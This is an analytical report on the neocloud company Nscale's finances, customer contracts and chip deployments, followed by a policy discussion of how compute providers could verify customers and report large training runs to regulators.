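At the end of August 2026, Nscale had $103.4 billion of customer commitments. Microsoft and Anthropic accounted for up to $88.4 billion, or about 85%. Anthropic's share was $44.6 billion, which leaves about $44 billion for Microsoft, under agreements that run until 2033. Other customers accounted for the remaining $15 billion.

Most of this is for services that Nscale cannot yet provide. A signed contract is a customer's promise to pay if Nscale delivers. It becomes active when the service starts, which may be years later. Even then, Nscale recognises revenue only month by month, as it provides the service. If Anthropic paid a year in advance, Nscale would have the cash but could not yet count it as revenue.

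Dina (2026), in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*, gives the figures from the updated prospectus that Nscale filed in November:

| | End of 2025 | Latest figure in the November filing |
|---|---|---|
| Active and signed contracts | $38.0 billion | $105.8 billion |
| Active contracts alone | $0.5 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Revenue | $33.0 million (full year) | $307.5 million (nine months to September) |
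| Total debt | $78.9 million | $5.5 billion (30 September) |

Active contracts were therefore about 6% of the total. They rose almost thirteenfold in under a year, and revenue for the nine months was 14 times that of the same period in 2025. But the net loss also grew, from $433.3 million to $1.69 billion. Debt was $137.4 million at the end of June, so the company took on nearly all of the $5.5 billion that summer.

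In August Nscale had nearly 289,000 chips active or contracted, according to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*, but only 50,000 were running by November. Most of the rest are Vera Rubin chips for sites that are still under construction or not yet begun.

Nscale relies on Nvidia for money as well as hardware. Nvidia committed $2 billion of the more than $3 billion in convertible financing (loans that can turn into shares) that Nscale arranged in September. Nvidia is not obliged to give Nscale priority for chips, lower prices or early access to new products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on the day the November filing appeared, and investors expect the company to slow its dealmaking.

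### Do neoclouds widen access?

Supporters of neoclouds can argue that they widen access by adding suppliers. AI developers could once rent large clusters only from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which also sell their own AI models or invest in firms that do. Anthropic, the best example of a developer with more choice, has signed large deals with Nscale, Fluidstack and SpaceX. These contracts make it less dependent on any one supplier and may help keep the market for advanced models from shrinking to the companies that own data centres.

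The opposing argument is that neoclouds mostly extend the reach of companies that are already powerful. Few companies can sign the long contracts that lenders want. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May, so its contract is little evidence that the market is open to small firms. Microsoft gets capacity that Nscale has to finance and build, and it could drop Loughton and its Monarch plan, leaving Nscale to look for power and tenants. Nscale also competes for scarce chips and grid connections with providers that might serve smaller customers.

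Nscale's British plan is a fair test because the government promoted it partly on the promise of access to chips. In *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*, the UK government promised that "British businesses will have access to the cutting-edge chips they need". Nscale planned up to 58,640 chips: 23,040 for Microsoft, 31,000 that OpenAI might eventually use, and 4,600 for a partnership with Nvidia's cloud service, which includes an online marketplace for AI developers. Only those 4,600 chips, 8% of the total, were directly for developers in general. Nscale gave no location or delivery date for them, and neither Nscale nor the government named a start-up or university that would use them.

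Still, 4,600 chips would be a lot for small developers. Isambard-AI in Bristol, Britain's largest public AI supercomputer, has 5,448 chips of an older and slower type, so Nscale's 4,600 would probably provide more computing power. But Nscale's chips would be for rent, while researchers can apply for free time on Isambard-AI, so a university with a good project and no money would gain little from another commercial marketplace.

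Signed contracts also don't show who ends up using the chips. As at Narvik, small firms could have rented Loughton's machines through Microsoft's cloud. Many people and companies likewise use Anthropic's models without renting chips. Such access is valuable, but Microsoft or Anthropic sets the price and terms. Access to a finished model also doesn't let a researcher study its inner workings or train a new one.

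On the evidence so far, Nscale has given a few very large buyers more choice of suppliers and done little for anyone else. This could change, because the $15 billion of commitments from other customers is large by European standards, and Nscale has agreed to buy Anyscale, whose software helps developers spread AI work across many machines, for about $1.65 billion. Some of Anyscale's existing customers may want to rent chips from Nscale directly. For public researchers to get access, a government would probably have to contract for the capacity itself. In its press releases, Britain promised access to Nscale's chips but announced no government order for any.

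## What Nscale could be required to check and report

To bill Microsoft and Anthropic, Nscale has to record how many chips each company uses and for how long. Since 2023 several researchers have proposed that governments use such records. Under their proposals, the company that rents out the chips would identify its large customers, report very large projects and, if the law required it, cut off a customer. The proposals cover compute providers in general, and they are harder to apply to Nscale than to Amazon or Google because Microsoft, one of Nscale's two main tenants, is a cloud company with its own customers.

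### Compute providers as intermediaries

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed applying banking's know-your-customer checks to compute. American banks must find out who ultimately owns a client and report suspicious activity to the government. Under their proposal, compute providers would do the same for any customer about to pass a set amount of computation, starting at the amount used to train the largest models of the time, such as GPT-4.

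The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of the customer's directors, and the identity of anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. It would ask what the compute is for. It would then check this information against government registries and sanctions lists, watch for changes in use, and report customers that fit a profile the government considers high-risk. One warning sign would be a request for much more compute than the leading models of the day need. Egan and Heim see an advantage over export controls, because a provider can suspend a service at any time, while a seller cannot take back a chip.

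Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) go further in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They want providers to protect the models on their machines from theft (as "securer"), keep records of who uses how much compute ("record keeper"), verify what customers tell regulators ("verifier"), and enforce rules by refusing or suspending service ("enforcer"). Providers already keep detailed records and can close an account quickly. Their security is weaker, since ordinary data-centre defences stop opportunists but almost certainly not state-backed hacking groups.

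Nscale has an advantage as an intermediary because it is not a frontier developer. Heim and colleagues worry about companies that both own the data centre and develop the model, or have close financial ties to the developer, because both sides then gain from false reports. Nscale could keep honest records on Microsoft and Anthropic, but it depends on them so heavily that it seems very unlikely to suspend either one unless a regulator ordered it to.

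*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (2025) proposes a more ambitious plan. Governments or an international body would require large providers to log all use under verified identities and to deny compute above a threshold to anyone unverified. The paper gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google as examples of providers. A regime limited to those three would leave a gap, since a customer they refused could go to a neocloud.

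### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. Providers know a customer's name, payment details and IP addresses, though a determined customer can fake some of these. They also know which chips the customer ordered and how many hours it used them, which is hard to falsify because the bill is based on it.

Providers also commonly measure power consumption and traffic between machines, and some measure how busy each chip is. They don't normally see the customer's code, data or model. They can judge the purpose of the work only from what the customer tells them and what they can infer from these measurements.

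How much Nscale can see of a customer's computing depends on the service it sells. Its entry on the British government's Digital Marketplace, a catalogue of cloud services for public bodies, lists "bare metal" machines as well as machines managed with Kubernetes or Slurm, two programs that assign work to computers. If Nscale runs Slurm for a customer, it can see how many machines a job occupies and for how long. A bare-metal customer installs all the software itself, so Nscale can see little more than power and network readings. A tenant as capable as Microsoft probably needs only the bare machines.

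Even those readings can help tell training from inference. A large training run keeps thousands of chips at a fairly steady load, with regular communication between them and little external traffic. In one set of experiments that Heim and colleagues cite, software using chip-level measurements told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than a commercial data centre's. A 5% error rate may also be too high if every false alarm goes to a regulator.

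Those experiments also didn't involve customers trying to disguise their workloads. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate disguise by 2026. Disguise is expensive because a training run that imitates something else wastes chip time, but a state or a criminal group might accept the expense.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster as raw evidence of how the chips were used, for cases where the parties do not trust each other's hardware. Further checks would still have to establish whether the use was lawful, and the method cannot find undeclared clusters.

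### How long a large training run would take

A provider can estimate the most computation a tenant could have performed without knowing anything about the model:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the work achieves. Nscale originally planned to install 23,040 GB300 chips at Loughton. If each has a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, their combined peak is 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would perform 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about five days.

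The same assumptions give these results for two other Nscale sites with GB300 chips:

| Site | Chips | Peak FLOP/s, 16-bit | Peak FLOP/s, 8-bit | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sines, first installation | 12,600 | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 6.3 × 10¹⁹ | 9 days | 92 days |
| Loughton, as planned | 23,040 | 5.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 5 days | 50 days |
| Texas, as planned for Microsoft | 104,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 5.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 day | 11 days |

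These times assume 16-bit arithmetic. Chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold for clusters at 10²⁰ operations a second. Loughton would have been below it at 16-bit precision and above it at 8-bit, so a rule based on a cluster's speed needs to state which precision counts. Sines is below the threshold at either precision, but a tenant there could still pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months.

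These figures are upper limits, because a tenant that rents Sines for three months may train one large model or 20 small ones, or may use it only to answer users' requests. A regulator can use the calculation to decide which tenants to ask about.

### Who reports what to whom

Several governments have adopted or proposed rules that bear on large data centres or the models inside them. They differ in whom they bind.

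| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Owners of large clusters; developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Clusters' size and location; training runs and safety tests | US government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US Commerce Department proposal (2024) | American cloud companies, including for their foreign resellers | Large training runs by foreign customers | Commerce Department | Not final when Trump revoked the order |
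| EU AI Act | Model developers | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | Duties began in August 2025 |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data centres of 500 kilowatts or more | Energy use, waste heat, data traffic | A European database | Reporting began in 2024 |
| Norway's Electronic Communications Act | Data-centre operators | Registration details | Communications authority, Nkom | In force since January 2025 |
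| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Larger data centres | Serious cyber incidents | Regulator and national cyber centre | Ministers introduced it in November 2025 |

The two American measures came closest to what Egan and Heim had proposed. The Commerce Department's version would also have made cloud companies verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small. Critics said this would harm privacy and American competitiveness. This requirement also rested on an older order, which Trump signed in January 2021, so it kept some legal basis without the 2023 order.

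The proposal would not have fitted Nscale well, because it covered foreign firms that resell American cloud services. At Sines and Narvik, Microsoft, an American firm, resells the cloud services of Nscale, which is British, so the duty would have fallen mainly on Microsoft.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the operator of a large computing cluster to identify any customer renting enough compute to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down that customer's work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, places its main duties on developers instead.

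The EU's AI Act does the same. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks. If Anthropic trained such a model at Sines and offered it in Europe, Anthropic, not Nscale, would have to report it. The Commission would have no record from the data centre to compare with Anthropic's figure unless it asked for one.

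European data centres have to report on their energy use. *Too Big to Ignore*, an overview by the law firm Travers Smith, describes this reporting alongside separate EU rules on the security of important infrastructure. The energy figures don't identify tenants, but they offer a rough check on computing capacity. At Loughton, Nscale planned about 2.2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 5,000 chips would draw about 11 megawatts, so an operator that declared 5,000 but drew 50 megawatts would need to explain the difference.

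Norway's register was meant to show the government who owns and runs each data centre and what services it offers. Britain's bill, as introduced, covers most data centres of 1 megawatt or more and gives operators 24 hours to send a first notice of a serious incident. BCLP's *Data Centre Investment in the UK* (2026) says the latest King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, suggests that ministers regard data centres as an essential service. The register and the bill both aim to keep data centres secure and running, but neither requires Nscale to report how much computation a tenant performs.

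Two further proposals could change what Nscale has to check and report. The European Commission announced a Cloud and AI Development Act in 2025, mainly to expand Europe's data-centre capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign clouds. The US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which would let the Commerce Department control access to advanced chips over the internet as it controls exports of the chips.

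*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that cloud providers report twice a year how many FLOP each customer could have used, in figures that auditors could check. The reports would help monitor remote access to chips, which the export rules still did not cover at the time. As a precedent, some foreign data centres with special permission to import American chips already keep inventories and file reports every six months.

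### When the tenant has customers of its own

Nscale can check Microsoft thoroughly and still not know who is using the chips at Sines through Microsoft's cloud. Similarly, a check on Microsoft might not show whether OpenAI was using the Narvik site.

Egan and Heim's list of possible checks includes, "where relevant", investigating anyone the customer sublets the compute to. Nscale deals with these users by contract. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* applies to its customers' users as well as its customers, and makes each customer responsible for its users' compliance, including with export-control law.

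This lets Nscale know whom to blame after a violation, but not who the users are. Exoscale, another European cloud company, has an *End user certificate GPU* that also requires customers to screen their own users and those users' owners against sanctions lists, and to keep records that an auditor can check. Nscale could add a similar clause, although Microsoft has enough bargaining power to refuse one that no law requires.

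Nscale could not sensibly do all the reporting itself, because it would need Microsoft's customer list, and Microsoft has good reasons not to give that to a supplier that also sells cloud services. Microsoft could do it all, since it knows its customers and already checks many of them. But Microsoft also develops its own models, so it would sometimes be reporting on itself, a conflict of interest that worries Heim and colleagues.

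It would be better for Nscale and Microsoft to report different things to the same regulator. Nscale would report how many chips each direct tenant had at each site and for how long. Microsoft would report which customers, and which of its own teams, had used large amounts of compute. The regulator could then compare the totals. Over 90 days, 12,600 chips provide about 27 million chip-hours. If Microsoft accounted for 20 million, including idle time and small customers, the regulator would know to ask about the other 7 million.

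Anthropic's contract is simpler because the tenant is also the developer. Nscale would report the chip-hours without needing to know anything about the model, and Anthropic would report any training run large enough to fall under the law.

American export law has a useful principle for cases in between. Avellar and Grunewald explain that an exporter that sees warning signs has to ask questions and cannot escape liability by avoiding the information. A similar rule for compute would stop Nscale from treating a little-known reseller the way it treats Microsoft. If the reseller suddenly rented 10,000 chips, Nscale would have to find out who wanted them.

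A reporting rule would also have to specify which government receives the reports. Heim and colleagues suggest that, to avoid disputes over privacy, American providers could report on customers in allied countries to those customers' own governments. Applied to Nscale, this would send reports about Narvik and Sines to Washington, because the main tenants at both sites are American. Norway and Portugal would learn nothing about the chips on their territory unless the United States shared the information. Reporting to the host country first would suit them better, and they also have the clearest power to inspect the buildings.

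### Evasion, confidentiality and cost

Customers can try to stay below a threshold by dividing their work. Bank customers did this when American banks had to report transactions above $10,000, and Congress made the practice a crime. An AI developer could train a model partly at Nscale and finish it at another provider, so that neither company saw the total amount of computing used.

Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is slightly above today's largest models, a developer of the next generation would have to spread its work over more than ten providers to stay below it, and few companies have clusters that large. This argument is good for training runs far above the threshold, but much weaker for a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the threshold is 10²⁶, because a developer could split that run between two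 providers.

Providers could share information to catch such cases, but Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict exchanges between competitors. Reporting to a regulator largely avoids that problem if all the providers fall under the same regulator or under regulators that cooperate.

Thresholds also become outdated. Egan and Heim expected this and proposed regular reviews, and the AI Act lets the Commission change the Act's threshold without new legislation. Twice-yearly totals of each tenant's compute use would become outdated more slowly, because they do not depend on a judgement about which training runs are dangerous, and they would also include inference.

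Privacy is a more serious objection to some kinds of monitoring than to others. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics consider know-your-customer rules for cloud companies incompatible with privacy law. It also questions whether providers could lawfully or profitably monitor customers' activity on a large scale. Heim and colleagues answer that the GDPR protects people's data much more strictly than companies', and that their scheme concerns a few large companies and relies mostly on billing records. This reasonably answers the objection to monitoring chip-hours, but it would not justify reading users' conversations with a model, which Nscale usually couldn't do anyway.

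The reports could also reveal commercial secrets. A rival that saw a sudden rise in Anthropic's chip-hours could infer that a new model was coming, so the regulator would have to keep the reports confidential. Still, Nscale already tells investors how many chips it has running and how much its largest contracts are worth.

Nscale does not appear to have taken a public position on compute reporting. Its marketing promises customers confidentiality and control. Nscale's *The importance of sovereign cloud in an AI era* contrasts the company with clouds under American law and offers customers "end-to-end visibility, access control and auditability". Data Centre Solutions' *AI control and confidentiality concerns* reports that Karl Havard, as Nscale's chief commercial officer, included regulatory compliance and transparency in his definition of sovereignty. In *Will Europe's AI Act fuel responsible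 innovation*, Havard called ethical regulation essential but said that Europe also had to stay competitive. These statements do not commit Nscale to giving a regulator its records.

The cost should be modest for a company whose tenants are few and large. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022, but banks have to check millions of people, while Nscale would mostly check companies already well known in the industry. Its planned purchase of Anyscale may bring many smaller customers, though most would probably fall below any sensible threshold. Heim and colleagues are more concerned about small providers, which might find the rules too expensive and leave the market to the hyperscalers.

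Someone also has to check that the provider complies. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. Inspections can also fail. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly smuggled servers to China and left non-working replicas with fake serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that machines actually run. They rate on-site inspections as highly effective but expensive, and customer checks as only moderately effective.

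A further weakness is that strict rules in one country may push work into another. If Portugal alone required these reports, Microsoft could move a sensitive training run from Sines to an Nscale site in Texas without changing supplier.
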